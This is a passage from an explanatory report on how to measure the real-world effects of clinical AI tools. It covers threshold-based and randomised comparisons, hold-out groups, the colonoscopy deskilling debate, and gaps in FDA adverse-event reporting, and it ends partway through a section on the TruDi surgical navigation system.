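He and colleagues argue that the two lowest figures are underestimates, because the methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to general changes over time instead of to AI. This argument is only partly convincing. If developers without AI also became more productive in those months, the methods are right to remove the shared rise, since that is the purpose of a control group. Removing it would be a mistake only if the supposed controls were benefiting from AI too.

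The usage logs classed 113 developers as never adopting AI, but some of them probably did, since 36 had written at least one pull request that the company had labelled as AI-authored. When the team counted these 36 as adopters and corrected some adoption dates, its estimate rose from 42% to 51%. Hospitals could make the same mistake if they treated a site's official launch date as the first day its staff used a model.

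The developers also chose when to start. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so the team compared changes instead of levels. Output was flat before adoption, then rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and 2 times after nine. This supports an effect that grows with use but doesn't prove one, because the models were also improving. The team tested for a jump at an invented release date in August 2025 and found one as large as those at the real releases, so it concluded that it couldn't separate the effects of different models.

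The drawback was in code review, where each reviewer's load roughly doubled and the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The rate at which developers reversed earlier changes did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but the study didn't measure defects or outages.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters would have largely missed this strain on reviewers. Both groups sent their work to the same reviewers, so a delay caused by the adopters' extra output would slow both and cancel out in the comparison. The same problem could arise with a sepsis alert if several hospitals share an intensive care unit and the alert's false alarms fill its beds. Patients from the waiting hospitals would also be harmed, so the estimated effect of the alert could be close to zero.

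## Comparing patients in the same months: thresholds, hold-out groups and randomised trials

Comparing patients treated at the same hospitals in the same months, some with the model and some without, removes most of the confounders that change over time. If the twelve hospitals start admitting older patients, lose experienced nurses or adopt new coding rules, these changes affect both groups alike and cancel out when the groups are compared. Evaluators can then use the patients without the alert to estimate what would have happened to the others without it, instead of projecting an earlier trend.

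The two groups still have to be similar. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 ward patients who set off an alert in one year. Among the 1,409 whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But clinicians chose whom to reassess, and they may have passed over patients who were already dying. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert could also have been counted in the second group only because nobody had reached them yet. The study adjusted for recorded differences between the groups, but this may not have corrected for either problem.

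For a comparison to be fair, the rule that decides which patients get the model must be unrelated to how they would fare without it. An alert threshold nearly meets this requirement, and random assignment meets it fully.

### Patients just above and just below a threshold

If an alert goes off at a score of 65, staff get a message about a patient who reaches 65 but not about one who peaks at 64, though the two are almost equally ill. A regression discontinuity design compares such patients. The analyst fits one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to those above it, and measures the gap where the lines meet the threshold:

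Effect at 65 = (expected outcome as the score falls to 65) − (expected outcome as the score rises to 65)

The lines are needed because sicker patients have higher scores, so simply comparing everyone above 65 with everyone below it would make the alert appear to cause deaths. Narrowing the band of scores around the threshold makes the patients more alike but leaves fewer of them to compare.

The design works if, without the alert, outcomes would have changed smoothly across the threshold. This assumption fails if staff can push scores to one side of the threshold, for instance by delaying a blood pressure reading to avoid an alert. It also fails if something else starts at the same score, such as a rule that a specialist must review the patient.

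Gallo, Shieh and colleagues applied the design at Stanford Hospital in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024). Four medical units used Epic's deterioration model, which rescores each patient every 15 minutes. When a score reached 65, the software sent the patient's nurse and doctor an alert with instructions to meet and work through a checklist. For 963 of the 9,938 patients, the highest score was within seven points of the threshold.

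| Outcome | Change at the threshold, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| The same, or death in hospital | −7.0 | −16.6 to +2.6 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to +5.6 |

The checks were reassuring. Patients' scores did not bunch on one side of 65, and age, other illnesses and the timing of the highest score showed no jump there. Among patients whose scores the software calculated but did not show to anyone, outcomes also did not differ clearly at the threshold (+2.7 points, from −3.7 to +9.1).

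The main result is still fragile, because its interval only just excludes zero and includes zero when the band is wider than nine points on each side. Rapid response calls and transfers also depend on staff decisions. A doctor who is already at the bedside because of the alert may not need to call the emergency team, so fewer calls don't necessarily mean healthier patients.

The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. Gallo and colleagues point out that staff may already recognise that patients with much higher scores are deteriorating, and that patients with much lower scores may have little to gain. An estimate that is accurate at a score of 65 could therefore be wrong for most of the patients the alert flags.

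The design can also miss harm to the whole ward. Suppose that without any alert, 15% of patients scoring about 65 would die. The alert draws nurses towards flagged patients, so 14% of those just above the threshold die and 17% of those just below it. The analyst finds a benefit of three percentage points, although the alert has lowered mortality by only one point above the threshold and raised it by two points below.

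A hospital could repeat the analysis every year to see whether the gap is shrinking, but few patients fall near the threshold. The Stanford study would have needed about fifty times as many patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.2-point effect on deaths.

### Two studies in Nairobi

Random assignment allows a comparison of all patients, whatever their scores. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool called AI Consult this way in early 2025. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

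Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits.

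In the main period, from March to mid-April, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (6.9% to 24.2%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%) than clinicians without it. The study's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%.

Patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the call. Patients may also be poor judges of their care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

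The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be better documentation. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A second trial began within days of the first study's end and measured patients' outcomes more thoroughly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics. They counted a treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

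After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. Records were again better with the tool, so both studies found that it improves what clinicians write down, but neither established whether it improves patients' health.

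The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but not a small change. It recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions. Detecting modest differences in events that rare would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

### What a trial at launch leaves out

A model's effect can change during a trial or soon after it ends. In the first month at Penda, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4%, and many clinicians left red warnings unresolved. The reduction reached 13% after managers began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues. If the coaching stopped, the benefit could shrink, and a trial that had already ended would not detect the change.

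*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of tools that advise human decision-makers. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they get used to the advice.

The software changes too. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as tied to one version of the model, and repeating a trial for every update would be slow and expensive. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, work out what an old trial can establish about a new version. Chen and Oberst presented the method at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). It rests on three main assumptions:

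- If two versions give the same output for a patient, the outcome is no worse with the better-performing version, because staff have more reason to trust it.
- If a version raises no alert, the patient fares as they would with no model at all.
- Outcomes have a known best and worst value, such as everyone surviving or everyone dying.

Suppose a trial at the twelve hospitals produced the figures from the earlier example, in which the alert flagged 250 of 1,000 patients and cut deaths from 150 to 110. A more accurate new version flags the same 250 patients and 50 others.

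| Patients | What the trial observed | Deaths with the new version, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 250 flagged by both versions | 60 deaths when flagged | 60 |
| 50 flagged only by the new version | 10 deaths when not flagged | 50 |
| 700 flagged by neither | 40 deaths when not flagged | 40 |

Nobody in the trial saw an alert for the 50 newly flagged patients, so the method has to allow for all of them dying. In that worst case, 150 patients die, the same number as with no alert, so the trial can't rule out that the update would undo the whole benefit. Assuming that all 50 die is unrealistically pessimistic, and Chen and Oberst suggest that an extra assumption, such as that a correct alert never harms the patient, may sometimes be reasonable. If the new version instead flagged fewer patients, the trial's control group would show how the patients it dropped fare without an alert.

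They recommend testing several models in the same trial, which makes a later version's outputs more likely to match something the trial observed. Testing several models also helps researchers check the second assumption. If patients whom neither model flags do worse under one model than under the other, that model's false alarms may be drawing staff away from them.

In their simulation, choosing the most accurate update would have been a mistake. One new model predicted the disease correctly for 62.5% of patients, and 48% survived when it was used. Another was correct for only 47.5%, but 71% survived. The more accurate model flagged the most obvious cases, where an alert made little difference.

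The method accounts for changes in the model but not in the hospital, because its bounds come from how patients and staff responded during the trial. If nurses have since tired of the alert, or a new treatment has changed who benefits from early warning, the trial's outcomes no longer apply, even to the version it tested.

### Keeping a hold-out group

The hospitals could keep measuring the effect by continuing to withhold the alert from a random share of patients, as a small permanent trial. Technology companies already do this. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) describes how Spotify withholds a small random share of its recommendations to account for users who would have played the recommended item anyway.

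The twelve hospitals could silence the alert for a random 10% of their sepsis patients. The table shows how long they would need to do this to have an 80% chance of detecting harm, if 15% of patients die without the alert. In the third column, the alert raises the death rate by 1.2 percentage points throughout. In the fourth, the increase starts at zero and grows by 0.1 points a month.

| Share held out | Patients without the alert each month | Months to detect steady harm | Months to detect growing harm |
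|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 29 | 23 |
| 20% | 200 | 44 | 27 |
| 10% | 100 | 78 | 32 |

The control chart would signal growing harm after about 16 months, sooner than a 10% hold-out would, but the chart cannot identify the cause. The hold-out is much faster with a measure that changes more than the death rate does. If 42% of patients with the alert get antibiotics late, compared with 30% of those held out, the hospitals could detect the difference in about six weeks.

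These figures apply if the hospitals randomise individual patients. Nurses would then care for patients with and without alerts on the same shift, and what they learned from one group could affect how they cared for the other. Randomising clinicians reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. One Penda clinician told the survey team that better notes also affected colleagues without the tool.

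Randomising groups requires more patients, because those who share a clinician or hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per group and ρ is the share of variation in outcomes that lies between groups. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. If ρ were the same for hospitals, the death rates of two sets of six hospitals would typically differ by about 1.6 points by chance, however many patients they treated. Comparing six of the twelve hospitals with the other six could then never detect a 1.2-point harm, unless the analysis also accounted for each hospital's earlier death rate.

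### The objection to withholding the model

People may object that a hold-out group denies patients a tool that its owners believe saves lives. If the alert lowers the death rate by two percentage points, holding out 100 patients a month leads to two more deaths a month. In Penda's first study, a young adult in the control group died after coming in with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The software had produced several red warnings about the case, but the clinician could not see them. An infant in the AI group also died after several red warnings, which the clinician may not have seen.

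A hold-out group is still justified because the alert may no longer benefit patients, and without such a group nobody would know. If the alert now adds 1.2 percentage points to the death rate, it causes about 11 extra deaths among the 900 patients each month who still have it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend hold-out groups for retraining on similar grounds.

The reply is strongest where the evidence of benefit is weak or old, and where staff can detect a lapse quickly from a measure such as late antibiotics. It is much weaker if the hospitals have to count deaths for 32 months. One compromise is to show staff the most urgent alerts for every patient. This would protect the patients with most to lose, but the hold-out would then provide no evidence about the alert's effect on them.

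### Switching the model off

A hospital without a hold-out group can turn the model off for a while and see whether outcomes improve. If every site does so on the same date, the comparison has the usual problems of a before-and-after study, as with Michigan's pause during the first COVID-19 wave. It is better to choose at random which sites switch off and when, while the others continue. Switching off can raise the recorded death rate if the alert had been adding mild cases to the count.

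Even a well-randomised off period may not show what outcomes would have been if the model had never been used, because staff have changed since it was introduced. Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects involved. Suppose death rates in month twelve depend on clinicians' experience of the alert as follows.

| Clinicians' experience of the alert | Death rate |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 15.0% |
| Got it this month | 13.0% |
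| Have had it all year | 14.5% |
| Had it all year and lost it this month | 16.5% |

The immediate effect is the change when clinicians first get the alert, here −2.0 points. The habituation effect is the further change as they get used to it, here +1.5. The sum of the two is the global effect, −0.5, which compares having the alert all along with never having had it. The skilling effect, here +1.5, compares clinicians who have just lost the alert with those who never had it. It may arise because clinicians who had the alert no longer look for early signs of sepsis themselves.

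A switch-off test compares the last two rows, so the alert seems to save two lives per 100 patients when its global effect is only 0.5 per 100. If the death rate among long-term users were 15.5%, the alert would be doing harm overall, but the test would still show a benefit of one percentage point. Silencing alerts at random for individual patients has the same flaw, because the nurses who treat the hold-out patients use the alert for everyone else.

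The relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to switch the model off tomorrow is 16.5%, at least until skills recover. Judging whether the model caused the decline requires the 15.0% figure, which a short off period cannot provide.

Changed habits can also bias the test the other way. During Penda's first study, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those for whom it ran silently. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them. If they kept those habits after losing the tool, an off period would understate its benefit. This may have affected Penda's second trial, because it began four days after the first study ended and some of its control clinicians had probably been using the tool until then.

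Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising clinicians to four patterns: always having the tool, never having it, starting at staggered dates and stopping at staggered dates. Comparing the groups gives estimates of all four effects, but they are less precise because each group is smaller. The design assumes that the software stays the same and that clinicians don't influence one another's decisions, which is doubtful on a shared ward. It also needs clinicians who have never used the tool, so a hospital has to plan the trial before giving everyone access.

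## A disputed case: colonoscopy after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the tube back out. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

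Many hospitals now use software that marks anything in the video that looks like a polyp, the general name for such growths. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it.

Doctors who get used to the software may search less carefully, and this would not show up in the software's accuracy figures. Suppose the software marks 95% of the polyps that appear on the screen. A doctor who used to bring 100 polyps into view now hurries and brings only 80 into view. The software marks 76 of them, which is still 95%. Reviewing the stored videos wouldn't reveal the decline either, because the camera never filmed the other 20.

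### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the equipment turned the AI on or off automatically according to the date. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the launch. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

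Before the launch, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the launch.

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, presents this as evidence of how quickly AI can erode doctors' abilities. But the main result compares two periods, and the trial's random allocation only makes the days with and without AI comparable after the launch. There were also no centres without AI to show what would have happened anyway.

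### Patients and workload

A change in patients' ages can explain only a small part of the fall. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower the rate by six points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised detection slightly.

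Other differences between the patients are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The study had no recorded reason for more than a third of its examinations. Its adjustment also grouped people having follow-up after earlier polyps with most other patients, although follow-up patients tend to have far more polyps. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of follow-up patients and 30% of those with symptoms. Detection in Poland fell in all five categories of reason for the examination, which is evidence against differences between patients as the explanation, but none of these falls was statistically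 significant.

Zhou also notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients were randomly allocated to examinations without AI. If staff could steer patients who seemed likely to have polyps towards AI days, detection on the other days would fall even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed.

The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the launch to 1,382 after it, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't test this. But the doctors may not have been much busier, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations and at least some of the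 additional ones replaced screening. The suspension of screening is therefore better evidence of a change in patients than of overwork.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3%, which is also lower than before the launch. If the software raised detection by about a fifth, as in the pooled trials, doctors working at their old standard would have reached about 34%. The same increase from 22.4% gives 27%, close to the actual figure. Unless the software helped much less here than in the trials, something seems to have lowered detection on both kinds of day. A change in patients or working conditions would do that, and so would a habit of inspecting less of the bowel.

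### Season and chance

The earlier examinations took place mostly in autumn and the later ones mostly in winter. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period to limit the influence of gradual changes, but they have no data from an earlier winter, so they can't tell whether detection usually falls at that time of year.

The fall also varied widely between centres.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, examinations without it | Change in points |
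|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The published interval for the six-point fall treats every examination as independent. If we treat the four centres as the units instead, the average change is −6.3 points, with an interval from about −14 to +2. Chance differences between centres could therefore account for the result, although all four changes were falls.

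Among the five female doctors, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the large falls at the centres with the highest starting rates could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why detection fell most at those centres, but it explains the overall fall only if the rate across all four centres was unusually high in the first period.

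The study's other measures are compatible with a real loss of skill, although *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that they are hard to reconcile with one because they did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but the data are also consistent with a fall of nearly half. Doctors found six cancers before the launch and eight after it, too few to compare. Less careful doctors would also probably miss small growths first, in which case the harm to patients may be smaller than the six-point fall suggests.

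### Skill or habit

Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits. A reminder might correct a habit but would not restore a lost skill, which needs practice. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors come to rely on the software and then concentrate less without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

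*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues about the study, describes a further possibility, which it calls skill reallocation. Doctors may practise spotting polyps less and pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This need not be harmful as long as they can still work safely when the software fails. The letter recommends tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the software off. A hospital that tracked only the combined rate could miss a loss of unaided skill, because help from the software would offset it.

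Another letter, from Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, discusses the detection of sessile serrated lesions, a type of polyp that the Polish study left out of its detection rate. In its reply, printed alongside van de Sande and colleagues' letter, the Polish team agrees that the loss could be larger for these polyps, which take more effort to recognise. The team describes its study as "hypothesis-generating" and calls for rigorous trials, with attention to control conditions and changes over time.

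The reply also repeats the original paper's suggestion that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using AI may have made doctors in the comparison groups worse at working without it. In Poland, AI appears to add 2.9 points to the detection rate if we compare days with AI to days without it after the launch, but both rates are below the 28.4% recorded before the launch. Zhou points out that applying this argument to the earlier trials requires knowing whether the doctors in each comparison group had already used AI.

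### Contrary evidence from Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had the AI software. The study matched 2,356 patients whose doctors used the software with 2,356 similar patients whose doctors did not, and tracked adenoma detection with CUSUM charts. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors whose adenoma detection rate was at least 25% before the centre introduced the software improved even when working without it, while the others showed no clear change.

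Three years is a much better period for studying slow harm than three months. But Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may also improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss caused by the software. Only a comparison with doctors who had never used the software could separate the effect of practice from the effect of the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. The editorial also mistakenly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were highly experienced.

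Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point to a different result in the Japanese data. Doctors working without AI found more large adenomas, more high-grade adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. Henry and East suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths.

In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team says unmeasured confounding is the more likely cause. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and the software mainly helps with small, subtle growths. This is partly persuasive, because even a distracted doctor would probably notice a cancer that size.

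In the reply, the cancer counts are 31 without AI and 16 with it, given as 1.8% and 0.7%, but these may not be percentages of patients. With 2,356 patients in each group, the counts would come to 1.3% and 0.7%. The published percentages would fit if they were shares of all the growths found, roughly 1,700 without AI and 2,400 with it. If so, finding more small growths would lower the percentage that were cancers even if doctors missed no cancers. The counts of high-grade adenomas are almost equal, at 79 and 72. The difference in cancer counts remains, but with groups of equal size, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and it was one of several comparisons.

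However, if hidden differences between patients could double the number of cancers in one group, as the team's defence assumes, they could also affect the adenoma detection rate. The rate without AI might have held steady because patients with more adenomas increasingly went to the rooms without it.

### Two larger studies from 2026

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that requires no laboratory confirmation.

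| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The part of their improvement that the inexperienced doctors seem to have kept is mostly due to a change in who did the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last. The odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, shows almost no change.

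For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about two. This is some evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The doctors went through the phases in a fixed order with no control group, and the measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which a less attentive doctor may miss first.

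Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors no longer have the software, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both papers, told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the Polish result.

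*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) includes the control centres that the Polish study lacked. It compared 42 randomly selected American veterans' hospitals that received AI devices with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so the devices added about 4.9 percentage points. The comparison doctors worked at hospitals that had not received the devices, so a loss of skill from using AI is unlikely to explain this benefit. But the study did not measure how well doctors performed without the devices after using them, and Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on skill remains undetermined.

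### A trial that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work both with and without AI, in random order. But if AI use causes a lasting loss of skill, doctors who start with AI will carry that loss into their period without it. By then the other group will have started using AI, so the trial will have no doctors who have never used it to serve as a comparison.

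A better design would randomly assign centres either to get the software now or to wait until the trial ends. At the centres with AI, the equipment would switch it off on random days, and staff would learn which days only after booking the patients. The main comparison, after a year, would be between examinations without AI at the two groups of centres. It would deal with the rival explanations as follows:

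- Season and national events, such as the suspension of screening, would affect both groups in the same months.
- Differences in patients, workload and doctors' experience would balance out on average, and data from before the launch would help to correct for any that remained by chance.
- Staff could not steer particular patients towards the days with AI.
- Regression to the mean and ordinary improvement with practice would affect both groups alike.

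Researchers should record how long doctors spend inspecting the bowel but not adjust for it in the main analysis, since hurrying may be part of the harm. Doctors would still know when the software was off, but the laboratory staff who confirm the adenomas would not have to know. If researchers removed the software from a random half of the AI centres after the first year, while the waiting centres continued without it, they would see whether any loss in detection fades.

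Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% probability would take about 820 examinations without AI in each group if the examinations were independent. If 3% of the variation lies between doctors and each does 100 examinations, each group would need about 3,300 examinations, or 33 doctors. Detecting a three-point fall would take about 136 doctors per group, and more if centres also differ. The veterans' study had 269 doctors at hospitals with devices and 547 at the others, so a trial on this scale is feasible.

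Making some centres wait for the colonoscopy software is also easier to defend than making them wait for a sepsis alert. According to Zhou, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software in 2025 because the evidence on cancer and deaths was so uncertain. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a large European trial under way should provide evidence on both.

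## Why reporting systems for medical algorithms miss slow harm

Researchers found the possible loss of skill in colonoscopy by looking for it, whereas regulators mostly wait for someone to report a problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software, and then relies heavily on reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths to monitor them once they are on sale (post-market surveillance). It publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The reports can reveal a sudden fault that somebody notices, but they are a poor way to find a slow rise in errors.

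### How a report reaches MAUDE

A report begins when someone suspects that a device has harmed a patient or gone wrong. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must by law report certain events. A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. These rules cover problems caused by user error and poor design as well as broken parts. The reporter classifies each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. The FDA (2026) also receives reports through MedSun, a network of over 300 clinical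 facilities, but their staff still have to notice that something has happened.

These rules grew out of a system for hardware such as stents and hip implants. When an implant breaks, a surgeon can see the break. A single prediction is harder to judge. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may have worked perfectly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that a fault in the predictions shows up only across a group of patients. If the software gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong.

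The same problem arises with a gradual decline. Suppose the alert at the twelve hospitals catches 60% of sepsis cases at launch and 52% a year later. An average hospital treats 83 sepsis patients a month, so the number the alert misses rises from 33 to 40. A doctor who reviews one of those 40 cases can't tell whether it is one of the seven additional misses, because the alert already missed 33 patients a month when it was new. If the doctor reported the case anyway, the manufacturer could truthfully reply that the software had never caught every patient.

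Some harm involves no software error. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors who find a triage tool unhelpful and ignore it. The doctors have no reason to file a report, because being unhelpful is not normally a reportable event. Nurses who had tired of a sepsis alert would have no reason to file one either, nor would a doctor who had come to inspect less of the bowel during colonoscopies.

### What the reports contain

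Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices, which the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, to 943 reports from the same years.

| Type of device | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies microbes in laboratory cultures | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
| Home blood glucose monitor | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
| Estimates blood flow in heart arteries from scans | 94 | 7 | 0 | 101 |
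| 17 other types | 216 | 32 | 0 | 248 |
| All | 857 | 84 | 2 | 943 |

According to the paper, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports about AI devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's table, where the four types of device with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%. Four individual devices could hardly account for more than that. The reports clearly come from a small number of products, but AI devices may not be unusual in this respect.

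Both recorded deaths involve the glucose monitor. In each case, the user's spouse told the company about the death. According to one report, the death had nothing to do with the device. According to the other, the user had many health problems and nothing suggested that the device was involved. FDA rules reserve the "death" category for cases where the reporter believes the device may have been responsible, so both reports seem misclassified.

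Other reports involve human mistakes. One patient had a negative result from the heart-scan software but later developed severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer filed this as an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made a mistake. Some users of the glucose monitor got wrong readings because they used expired test strips. These cases matter for product safety, but a count of reports doesn't separate them from errors by the algorithm.

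All 943 reports lack the location of the event, and 32% lack its date, compared with 22% across all devices in MAUDE. An investigator needs dates to compare outcomes before and after a software update, and locations to compare hospitals that have the software with hospitals still waiting for it. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device, so an investigator can't use it to calculate the rate of events per use.

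Even the number of reports differs between studies. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, used authorisation numbers to match 691 devices to reports in MAUDE. They found 489 reports and one death, and only 36 of the devices had any report. Babic and colleagues found about twice as many reports, and two deaths, for a broadly similar group of devices.

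### The TruDi sinus surgery system

The best-known case of reports rising after a company added AI to a device is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The February 2026 Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted the reports. The system had been on sale for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning.

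| | Before AI (about 3 years) | After AI (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 8 | At least 100 |
| Reports per year | 2.7 | At least 25 |
| People injured | 1 | At least 10 |
| People injured per year | 0.3 | At least 2.5 |

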